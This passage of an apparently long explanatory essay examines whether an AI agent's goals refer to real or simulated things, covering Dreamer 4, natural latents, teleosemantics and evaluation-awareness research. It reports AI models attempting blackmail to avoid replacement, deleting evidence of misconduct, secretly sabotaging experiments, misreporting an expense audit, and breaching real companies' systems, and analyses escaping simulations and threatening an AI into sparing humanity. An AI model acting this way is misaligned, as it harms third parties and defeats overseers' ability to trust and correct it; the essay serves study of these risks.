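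An agent that gets no reward in labelled simulations could likewise learn only that reward stops when the label appears. Even if it learned that simulated paperclips don't count, the designers could only have contrasted their own world with simulations inside it. Every reward they gave would therefore fit both "paperclips in the designers' world" and "paperclips in base reality". If their world is itself a simulation, they have no example from base reality to show the agent.

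When hypotheses fit the data equally well, the agent's prior determines which one it favors. Cohen thinks that a chess-playing agent would reasonably ignore the possibility that it is on Earth and gets its reward from a computer that simulates the game, because this is far more complicated than getting reward for winning at chess. The base-reality hypothesis would be similarly complicated for an agent whose model contained only a workshop. But Cohen points out that an agent that already has to model computers and cameras can state the signal hypothesis with little added complexity. By the same reasoning, an agent that has read a great deal about simulations can easily state the base-reality hypothesis.

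His argument concerns advanced agents that form hypotheses about where their reward comes from and can test them with little effort. Hear This Idea mentions that some people deny that training with reward makes a system want reward. If they are right, we have to look at what training does produce.

### How an agent comes to pursue diamonds

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learns to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own world model. It never plays the game during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions.

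The system's tokenizer compresses each video frame into numbers from which it can reconstruct the picture, even when random patches are missing during training. It has no information about tasks or rewards at this stage, so it encodes diamonds only because they affect how the screen looks. The dynamics model learns to predict the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions.

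Reward comes in after this. The dataset records events in the game, such as a player obtaining an item, and Hafner and colleagues use these records to mark when a player completed one of 20 tasks. They give the dynamics model an extra input that indicates the current task, and the model produces an output *h*ₜ at each time step. A small network called the reward head learns to predict reward from this output. The reward part of its training loss is

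−Σₙ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

where rₜ₊ₙ is the recorded reward *n* steps later, for values of *n* from 0 to 8. The loss is low when the reward head gives a high probability to the rewards that the records contain.

The task input can affect the predicted reward and the choice of action, but it can't directly affect the predicted video. Without this separation, the model might learn to predict a diamond because the current task is to find one.

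Finally, the agent practises without Minecraft running. The dynamics model generates imagined sequences of play, in which a policy head chooses the actions and the reward head supplies the rewards. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to better predicted results, and leaves the dynamics model unchanged.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the actual game over 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, which players need to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average to get a diamond. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning only from recorded play.

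The agent's goal could concern at least four things.

| What "diamond" could refer to | Does success in imagination produce one? | Does success in the game produce one? |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon crystal | No | No |
| An item stored by the Minecraft program | No | Yes |
| A picture of a diamond on the screen | Only in compressed form | Yes |
| An output *h*ₜ for which the reward head predicts reward | Yes | Usually, if the reward head is accurate |

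The agent's goal is unlikely to refer to carbon. Minecraft's designers presumably named the diamond item after the gem, but the agent never receives the word. Its task input is just a position in a list of 20, so it can't inherit the word's reference as a language model might. Hafner and colleagues note that they could easily have described the tasks in text instead.

The stored item is probably the best candidate for what the goal refers to, since the event records used to train the reward head came from the game. But the policy improved by producing outputs that the reward head scored highly, whether or not the game would have provided a diamond. Training limits this gap between the scores and the game in two ways. It penalizes the policy for departing too far from human play, and it uses ordinary sequences for the dynamics model, since selecting successful ones could make the model's predictions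 too optimistic.

The model also may not represent a diamond as a lasting object. It can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes become unclear or change. If the player puts a diamond in a chest and walks away for a minute, the model may keep no record of it. It would be hard to define a goal that a diamond exists somewhere, seen or unseen, in terms of such a model. Still, human players who tried 16 tasks inside it could complete 14, including some that involved placing blocks and riding boats. In the best earlier model compared, they could complete 5.

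Reward may have little effect on which variables a model of this kind learns. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that also found diamonds, but learned by playing the game. Across a set of tasks, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict reward. So if the model has no variable for an unseen diamond, adding a reward for diamonds may not create one.

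*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training with that of language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before training on sequences they generate. Unlike Dreamer 4, a language model serves as both the policy and the world model, so training it to get more reward could change the variables in which its goal is stated. Dreamer 4's variables stay fixed during this second stage.

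### When two models must share a variable

Dreamer 4's designers had event records to connect reward to the game. Without such records, they would have to hope that the agent's model contained a counterpart to their own concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a counterpart to its concept.

They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. For example, X₁ could be a photograph of the workshop bench taken in the morning and X₂ one taken in the afternoon, with nobody touching the bench in between. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

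- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either observation alone.

The number of paperclips on the bench is a natural latent if it accounts for everything the photographs have in common and each photograph shows it clearly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one.

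By their theorem, if the first agent's variable is natural, it is a function of the second agent's variable, provided that the second agent's variable satisfies mediation. Everything the two observations have in common must pass through the second agent's variable. This includes the first agent's variable, so the second agent's variable must determine it. The converse also holds, because the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, so the first agent has a guarantee only if its variable can be worked out from each of them.

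The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities usually match, but not always. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

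This result partly helps the workshop agent that discovers it is in a simulation. Its new model contains a register that records the paperclips on its bench. If the new model still explains what the photographs have in common, then by the theorem the old variable "number of paperclips" is a function of the new variables, so the agent still has the information it needs to keep counting.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for a metal paperclip outside the simulation, or for whether the workshop is in base reality. An observer can't work out either from a photograph of the bench, so both fail redundancy. The theorem also doesn't determine what a shared variable refers to. A simulated agent and an unsimulated one can have the same natural latent, but for an externalist it refers to bits for the simulated agent and bent metal for the unsimulated one.

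Natural latents may also work better for kinds of things than for individuals. If someone replaces the hospital agent's patient with an identical twin at noon, the morning and afternoon observations could still share a natural latent, even though the goal concerns only one twin.

Some statisticians doubt that latent variables refer to anything beyond the data. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that calling verbal ability "whatever certain tests have in common" is only shorthand for saying that the test results are correlated. If the same is true of a latent variable for paperclips, a goal about that variable is really a goal about observations. An exact natural latent fits Everitt's description fairly well, since either observation is enough to calculate it. But in realistic cases, as with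 the coin, the match is only approximate, so an observation can be misleading about the variable. The missing person could then be unhappy even though all the evidence suggests otherwise.

### Good predictions without the expected variables

The theorem assumes that both agents' latent variables explain what the observations have in common. It doesn't determine which variables a neural network will learn in practice. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions (about 20 billion tokens). The transformer learned to predict orbits accurately.

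Newton's mechanics explains these orbits by the force on each planet. The researchers adapted the network to new tasks to test whether it generalized as though it relied on the variables in Newton's theory, and found only a weak tendency to do so. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the model a network learns depends on how much of a planet's past it can use. Networks that could use a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, which is how Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. Networks limited to two positions learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, which is needed to apply Newton's laws, but not enough to fit an ellipse directly.

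So if designers gave the agent a goal about the force on a planet, its model might have no variable for that force, even if it predicted the planet's path very well. A goal about the planet's position would be easier to attach to the model, since both kinds of model predict position. The workshop agent's goal may be more like the goal about position, because paperclips fairly directly affect what its camera shows. But if the simulation is faithful, the camera shows the same thing whether or not the workshop is in base reality, so training the agent to predict its observations gives it no reason to represent whether the workshop is simulated.

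The experiments used small artificial problems, so they don't show that networks in general lack variables for objects. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that current networks contain many structures people can interpret. A language model may well have a variable for whether a situation is simulated, because the people who wrote its training text often mention it.

### Asking the model directly

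If a network does represent paperclips, designers might extract that information and define the goal in terms of it. In a 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and designers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the first network's internal variables.

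People can label the training examples only where they know the answer, so two different reporters could fit all the labels. One translates the predictor's variables into a true answer, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ once a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture, just as the world-state and signal hypotheses differ in the case of the piece of paper. Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't necessarily help, because a correct translation from a large and unfamiliar model may be very complicated.

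Even a truthful reporter needs to know what a question is meant to cover. Some researchers illustrate this with surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image. All its organs look healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use the molecules in ordinary food. A diamond that undergoes the same change is still a diamond in a vault. The reporter has to know something about what people value in dogs and diamonds to see that mirroring matters only for the dog.

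The reporter could label such cases "ambiguous", and the agent could stick to plans with clear results. An agent in an ordinary workshop could then avoid writing simulations. This doesn't help an agent that may have spent its whole life in a simulation, because if simulated paperclips are ambiguous, so is every paperclip it could make.

*Half-baked idea*, a post on an online forum, tentatively proposes that designers describe the goal's objects by how they behave. To make an AI care about the animals in a room rather than their images on a camera, designers would specify properties such as size and continuous movement. The AI would then look for a world model that contains as many such objects as possible. It would reject a model of the screen alone, because most such objects never appear on the screen. A commenter objects that atoms or cells might also fit the description. Animals in a simulated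 room would fit it too, so the proposal favours the surrounding-world reading.

### Training as a kind of selection

Philosophers have met a similar difficulty in saying what an animal's brain states represent. A frog flicks its tongue when a small dark thing moves past. The brain state that triggers this might represent a fly or a pattern on the frog's retina, since both were present whenever the frog caught something. Cohen calls the world-state and signal hypotheses "distal" and "proximal", terms he takes from this debate about the problem of distal content.

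Teleosemantics is the view that a state represents what its history of selection gave it the function of representing. Ruth Millikan, who helped develop the view, argues that the frog's state represents food rather than a pattern on the retina, because this mechanism helped frogs survive by often getting them food. Karen Neander, who also defended teleosemantics, thought that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

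Training resembles selection because it keeps the changes to a network that improve its score. In Dreamer 4, training kept the reward head weights whose predictions matched the game's event records, which suggests that the reward head's function is to indicate when a player gets the item. The policy first learned to imitate people playing the game, but was then trained to raise the reward head's predictions, with no game running. Under teleosemantics, the two parts may therefore have somewhat different contents.

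The comparison with the frog fails for an agent that gets its reward from a camera, because the agent would score as well by producing pictures of paperclips as by making real ones, while a frog that ate pictures of flies would starve. The agent's training alone therefore gives less support to the world-state hypothesis than evolution gives to Millikan's view. Developers could restore some of that support by inspecting the bench and keeping only the agents that have made real paperclips.

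Teleosemantics gives almost no support to the base-reality reading. Selection can give a state the function of indicating something only if that thing helped to explain past success. The success of an agent that has always lived in a simulation came from simulated paperclips. Even for an agent outside a simulation, success came from bent metal, and the fact that the metal was in base reality doesn't help to explain it. Teleosemantics fits the origin-world reading better, because an agent that has just moved to a new world keeps its history of selection, though further training there could give its states new functions.

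Many philosophers find this dependence on history hard to accept. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of him by chance. The duplicate would behave just as he did, but on a strict teleosemantic view it would have no thoughts about anything, because it had no history. In a less fanciful version, two developers each train an AI agent, one in a real workshop and the other in a faithful simulation, and end up with exactly the same weights. Teleosemantics implies that the first agent's goal refers to bent metal and the second's refers to features of a program, and examining the weights could not reveal the difference.

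## How do current AI systems act when they think a situation is not real?

We might be able to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its goal is about real or simulated things, even if we can't tell from its weights. If the hospital agent doesn't count simulated patients as patients, we might expect it to take less care with a patient once it decides that the ward is simulated. Most of the evidence is about a slightly different belief, that the situation is a test. The two beliefs usually go together because developers test models in simulated settings, but some tests involve real situations, as when an examiner watches a trainee doctor treat a real patient.

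### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes tests in which 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, each managed email for a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with another AI. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when the company's plans conflicted with a goal in its instructions, and in 86 per cent when there was no such conflict.

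Anthropic then added an instruction for the model to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before continuing. Anthropic ran this version 500 times with Claude Opus 4 and sorted the runs by what the model concluded in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| It was in a real deployment | 21.4 per cent | 55.1 per cent |
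| It was in an evaluation | 64.8 per cent | 6.5 per cent |

In the remaining 13.8 per cent of runs, the model didn't commit itself either way.

These rates amount to about 59 cases of blackmail in 107 runs and 21 in 324, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But Anthropic didn't control whether the model concluded that the scenario was real. The same reasoning led to both the conclusion and the action, so something else in the reasoning could explain both. For example, if the model was already heading towards blackmail, it might have written that the scenario was real because a threat makes little sense otherwise. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its behaviour, and says it can't be sure what the model believed.

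The result doesn't quite fit the idea that a model cares less about simulated people. Blackmailing a fictional executive hurts nobody, so the model has one less reason to hold back in a test. But the plan to replace the model is also fictional, so blackmail gains it nothing. If the model's words refer only to real things, both the harm and the benefit disappear, and we can't predict from this alone whether it will blackmail more or less.

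### What models recognize without saying so

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute reports testing the model in settings that closely resembled ordinary use. In 9.8 per cent of runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the institute showed it records of real use paired with synthetic copies and asked which was which, it was right 95 per cent of the time.

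*EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats how often models say they are being tested as a lower bound on how often they recognize it. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer say this less than 1 per cent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, in six models. In all six, a simple classifier could use the activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

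Some tests are already hard to interpret because models can recognize that they are being tested. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios because the model often said it was in a test and probably recognized this even when it didn't say so.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Similarly, someone who can tell butter from margarine in a taste test may eat their toast without noticing which is on it.

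### Changing the model's internal representation

Researchers can study how a model's recognition that a situation is not real affects it by changing that recognition directly. They record the model's activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for "The following is a real scenario", then subtract one set from the other to get a direction that roughly represents being fictional. They then push the activations along or against that direction while the model runs, which is called steering.

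Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from its awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the results of suppressing several directions in the model related to testing, including one for living in a simulation or dream.

| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with a direction suppressed |
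|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct, 100 prompts | Over 80 per cent | None | Up to 8–9 per cent |
| Opportunities to sabotage research, 50 prompts | 100 per cent | None | Up to a few per cent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10 per cent | None | None |

In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. It normally refused, but it deleted the files when Anthropic suppressed an internal direction representing being tested. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misconduct, so the deletions probably weren't caused by disturbing the network in general. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases in the first test and over 40 per cent in the second. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains only part of the newer model's good behaviour, though the suppression may have left some of that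 awareness in place.

In another scenario, the model ran a mine and learned that poisoned water was reaching nearby villages. It normally said this looked like a test and refused to continue. When Anthropic suppressed a direction in the model that represents fake or suspicious content, the model kept the mine running and called the villagers' illness a "manageable trade-off". If the model cared about the villagers only when it thought they were real, making the scenario seem less fake should have made it more protective of them.

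However, steering a model may change more than whether it thinks a situation is real. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, which often mentions tests in its reasoning. They found 5,000 neurons whose activity differed when the model mentioned tests, and fixed each at its average activity from the rest of the reasoning. The model then almost never mentioned tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test anyway, and the reduction in mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the overall drop in refusals.

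Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of tests stayed rare. So about half of the original effect came from weakening refusal directly. Something similar could have happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts it used to find the directions didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

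Evaluation awareness doesn't always make models behave better. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models towards test awareness made them comply with more requests, including harmful ones. Steering them away from it had mixed effects. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering two models to suppress evaluation awareness didn't increase self-preservation in either one.

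In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional AI experiment that it had objected to, and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that suspecting a test made the model behave better. Anthropic likewise reported in 2026 that evaluation awareness had so far affected Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour only modestly.

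### When a model takes real systems for simulated ones

An AI model can mistake something real for a simulation and harm it for that reason, although some people hope that an AI would behave better if it suspected it was in a simulation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic released on 30 July 2026, describes this mistake happening. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model's task was to find a secret hidden in a fictional network. The prompt described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

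Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model mistook the real company for its target. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Evidently, the model could believe that a system was real and still think it was allowed to attack it.

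Claude Mythos 5 considered early on whether it was on the real internet. It wrote that if so, the step it was planning would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the digital certificates securing its connections and thought the date, in 2026, showed that the environment was staged. The certificates and the date were genuine. The model never returned to the question, and it mistook real automated software's responses to its actions for a scripted part of the test. Its actions affected 15 real systems.

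An agent can use facing mirrors to test for a simulation only if it knows what real physics looks like, and Mythos 5 may have had a similar problem. A model's training data stop before people start using the model, so it will encounter real things it has never seen. If it takes unfamiliar things as signs of a simulation, it will be wrong more often as its knowledge gets older.

Futurism quotes Anthropic's earlier view that when a real situation seems outlandish to a model, raising doubts about whether it is real is safer than playing along with something harmful. Mythos 5 did raise doubts, but used them to justify going ahead. Anthropic thinks the model's behaviour fell short of ideal whatever it believed.

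The last model, an internal research version, also assumed that the systems it reached were simulated and that its actions were harmless. Later in the run, it noticed that one system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that this system was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5's reasoning is some of the clearest evidence that a model may object to harming real things but not simulated ones. It said an action would be unacceptable if the situation were real, then took that action because it believed the situation was simulated. The research model's behaviour also fits this pattern, but Opus 4.7's doesn't. Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. All three models had also been told they were in a simulation, so their mistake was partly to trust their instructions.

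### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model in charge of a simulated ward gives a patient less care after deciding that the ward isn't real. It behaves as if "the patient" didn't refer to the simulated patient. This fits the view that the model learned what the word refers to from people who used it for real patients, but there are other explanations.

The model might be playing a role. Willison notes that Anthropic's discussion of the blackmail study mentions Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun on the wall in the first act of a play should go off later. An affair revealed just before a shutdown is a similar setup. A model that had learned how stories go might use the affair because that seemed like the next step in the plot, without having any view about whether the executive existed.

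In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that models that recognize a test sometimes misbehave to win approval, by giving researchers the interesting result they seem to want. They compared the activations of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on responses written with and without monitoring. Features related to ratings differed about three times as much as any other group, including those related to getting caught or protecting the model's goals. But Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods can't distinguish approval-seeking from deliberate scheming.

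Anthropic found a related pattern in an early version of Claude Opus 5. The model was auditing expenses, and nobody had mentioned grading. It noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote that it would point out the overlap. At that point, a tool that translates the model's activations into words produced "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report included the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

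Or the model might be repeating what people write. Its training text contains many statements that nobody gets hurt in a drill or a video game. The word "simulation" in a prompt could lead the model to write something similar and act on it, even if it had no view about which patients exist.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations are hard to separate because a typical test changes several things at once. The patients are simulated, somebody is grading the model, and the prompt reads like a story. An experiment could vary each of these independently.

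Suppose the hospital agent books appointments for volunteers, who have agreed that a careless booking may make them wait twenty minutes. Before each booking, the agent can check the volunteer's other commitments, which slows it down. The researchers record how often it checks. They randomly assign each run either real volunteers or simulated ones with similar records, and truthfully tell the agent which it has. They also vary whether the grader rewards speed or checking, and whether the instructions describe the agent as careful or careless. In half the runs, they replace words like "real" and "simulated" with invented terms that they define for the agent.

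| Explanation | When the agent should check more often |
|---|---|
| Its word "patient" leaves out simulated patients | When the volunteers are real, whatever the wording |
| It is seeking approval | When the grader rewards checking |
| It is playing a role | When the instructions portray it as careful |
| It is repeating familiar text | When the volunteers are real, but only if the instructions use familiar words |

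More than one explanation could be partly right. Because the assignment is random, the researchers could estimate how much each factor matters. Anthropic couldn't do this by sorting runs based on what Claude Opus 4 wrote.

The agent might not believe what it is told. Baek and colleagues found that models still classified 15 to 55 per cent of conversations as tests after being told that the users were real. The researchers could copy each run at the moment of booking and ask the copy whether the volunteer was real. They could also steer the agent's representation of the volunteer while preserving whatever makes the agent careful in general, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal. But the agent might notice the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained models to detect steering, and the best model succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time.

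Even if the agent ran its checks only for real volunteers, it might still use the word "patient" for the simulated ones and just care less about them. The researchers could test this by giving it three real patients and five simulated ones in a day, then asking how many patients it had booked. An answer of eight would mean it applied the word to both kinds but took care only with the real ones, while an answer of three would mean it left the simulated patients out.

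On an externalist view, though, even an answer of three would show only how the agent applies the word, not what the word refers to. Someone who calls fool's gold "gold" misapplies the word, but it still refers to gold. Oscar and Toscar would count glasses of water in the same way, so an experiment that recorded only their behaviour could not show that their words refer to different liquids.

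## How would each answer change what an agent does?

An agent's behaviour may not reveal what its goal refers to, but we can work out what the agent should do under each of the three readings. The calculation is simplest for the workshop agent, which has bent its tenth length of wire and has to decide whether to stop.

### When the agent can stop

Suppose the agent has counted its paperclips and is 99.9 per cent sure that there are ten, if simulated ones qualify. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in a simulation. Assume for simplicity that any simulation runs directly in base reality, and that nobody there will make ten paperclips unless the agent causes them to.

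On the surrounding-world reading, the goal is satisfied if the count is right, so the probability is 0.999. On the base-reality reading, the count has to be right and the workshop has to be unsimulated:

0.8 × 0.999 ≈ 0.799

Now suppose that if the agent is simulated, further effort gives it a 1 per cent chance of getting ten paperclips made in base reality, perhaps by persuading the people who run the simulation to bend some wire. This adds

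0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

and brings the total to about 0.801. The gain is small, but it is twice as much as the agent could get on the surrounding-world reading by recounting its paperclips for ever. If effort costs the agent nothing and it has no other goal, it should make the attempt, although its bench already holds everything its designers asked for.

In general, if *p* is the probability of being simulated, *c* is the agent's confidence in its count and *q* is its chance of reaching base reality from inside a simulation, the probability of success on the base-reality reading is

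(1 − p)c + pq

The second term is zero if *q* is zero, which requires the agent to be certain that it can't affect base reality from a simulation. Such an agent gains nothing by trying and can only go back to checking its count. But if it thinks it has one chance in a million of succeeding, trying still adds 0.0000002, which is more than it gets by doing nothing.

Designers might try to prevent this by telling the agent to stop once it is 99 per cent sure of success. On the surrounding-world reading, it stops at once. On the base-reality reading, it is only 79.9 per cent sure, and more counting cannot raise that above 80 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to bring its probability of being simulated below about 0.9 per cent, so the stopping rule would give it a reason to investigate whether its world is simulated. A threshold of 75 per cent would work, but the designers would need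 to know in advance how probable the agent thinks it is that it is simulated.

The origin-world reading falls between the other two. If the 20 per cent consists of a 15 per cent probability that the agent has always been simulated and a 5 per cent probability that somebody moved it recently, only the recent move would threaten its goal.

| Reading | Probability that the goal is satisfied | Most it can gain by recounting | Gain from a 1 per cent chance of reaching the relevant world outside |
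|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding-world | 0.999 | 0.001 | None |
| Origin-world | 0.949 | 0.00095 | 0.0005 |
| Base-reality | 0.799 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

The base-reality reading gets worse if simulations can be nested. *Message to Any Future AI* claims that most simulations have several levels and that an AI can't know how many are above it. An agent that escaped into the world outside would still have to ask whether that world was simulated too.

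### What can still go wrong on the surrounding-world reading

The remaining 0.001 stands for ordinary miscounting, such as when two paperclips tangle together or the agent counts one twice. Externalism doesn't help with these errors or with evidence that somebody has staged.

A physicist who has always lived in a simulation might try to work out its laws from fabricated evidence, such as reports of eclipses that the simulation's physics would never produce and data from a simulated particle collider that nobody ever switched on. Even if Chalmers is right about simulated worlds, her theory would be false because it wouldn't fit the simulated world. The workshop agent would be in the same position if the program showed it ten paperclips at every inspection but had only nine in its records of the bench.

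Experiments may not expose this kind of staging. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that anyone able to simulate a whole planet could probably also monitor it in complete detail. They would know beforehand about any experiment to test whether we live in a simulation, and could fake the results if they cared about them. A surrounding-world agent can ignore faked results about whether its world is simulated, since its goal doesn't depend on that, but it still has to care whether its paperclips are faked.

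In *Illusory world skepticism*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora who builds a simulation to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives it a fake history, an invented religion and laws unlike those of her own world, and fills it with AIs that spread falsehoods. On Chalmers's view, the strange laws needn't deceive anyone, since they are the real laws of that world if the program follows them. The fake history could still deceive people, because its events never happened anywhere, even in the simulation.

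This matters for any goal that depends on the past. Suppose the hospital agent's simulation began on Wednesday, with records of a patient who came in on Monday with pneumonia. If the program started with the patient already healthy, the agent finds her well on Thursday and concludes that she has recovered, although she was never ill. Similarly, the workshop agent's paperclips might not be new in the required sense if they were on the bench when the program started and the agent's memories of bending them are false.

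The simulation may also stop. If the goal is that ten new paperclips exist at some time, stopping the program afterwards makes no difference. But suppose the paperclips have to last a year, and any simulation the agent is in has a 10 per cent chance of ending before then. The probability of success on the surrounding-world reading falls to 0.999 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.979. If the agent could halve the risk by pleasing whoever runs the program, it would raise that probability by about 0.01, five times what the base-reality agent gained by trying to reach the world outside. So an agent with a goal about simulated paperclips can also have a reason to influence the people outside, because they control the computer.

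### Threatening an AI with its own simulation

Some people hope to use this interest to protect humanity from an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, that becomes powerful enough to take over the world. If such an AI thought it might be in a simulation run by people who would punish or reward it, it might leave humanity alone. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007.

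Nelson imagined an AI that wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. He proposed making a public promise years beforehand. If humanity succeeds in building a friendly AI instead, Nelson will ask it to create a copy of the dangerous AI, with the same beliefs and observations the original would have had, and run the copy until it has to decide whether to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it spares mankind, he will let it finish. A dangerous AI that has read the promise can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may spare mankind to be safe.

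In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of influence anthropic capture. The name comes from anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about which of several possible observers one is, and is unrelated to the company Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2026 that people or AIs might commit to simulating an AI to influence its decisions, and that the AI might then behave very differently if it cares about the possibility of being simulated.

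Whether an AI cares that its world may be simulated depends on its goal. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and takes its goal to be about the world around it, even if that world is simulated. Suppose also that this world contains a thousand planets it could turn into paperclips. If it spares the Earth, it gives up one planet. If it seizes the Earth, it loses all thousand if it is in a simulation and Nelson's successors stop the program. It should spare the Earth if the probability of being in such a simulation is more than one in a thousand. At 20 per cent, it would lose 200 planets on average by seizing the Earth.

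On the base-reality reading, the same threat has no effect on an AI that wants paperclips. If it is simulated, its world contains nothing it values, so it loses nothing when the program stops. If it isn't simulated, it gains a planet by seizing the Earth. Its expected gain is therefore (1 − p) × 1 planet, which is positive even if it is 99 per cent sure that it is simulated. It acts as though it were in base reality because that is the only case in which its choice affects anything it values.

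Nelson's example avoids the problem because his AI wants a calculation, and a simulated calculation counts on either reading. Switching off the copy therefore deprives the AI of something it wants. If he had chosen an AI that wanted paperclips, his threat would have depended on the surrounding-world reading.

### Offering planets outside the simulation

Matolcsi's version would also influence an AI that cares only about base reality. He proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals and spreads through the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of them, the people outside watch whether it leaves the humans alive and free, prevents other dangerous AIs and changes its own code so that it will never harm the humans. It must make that change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it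 is simulated. If it does all this, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is simulated, it gets at most a server to run on.

Suppose the AI gives probability *p* to being in one of these simulations, takes itself to be in base reality otherwise, and values each planet equally. It should spare the Earth if

10p > 1 − p

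or if *p* is more than 1/11, about 9 per cent. At 20 per cent, it gains 1.2 planets on average. The ten planets are outside the simulation, so the AI can fill them with the paperclips that count on the base-reality reading. A surrounding-world AI might have less use for them. If its word "paperclip" refers to features of a program, it would want the planets mainly as material for computers that could run more of its own world, or it might prefer to be left where it is.

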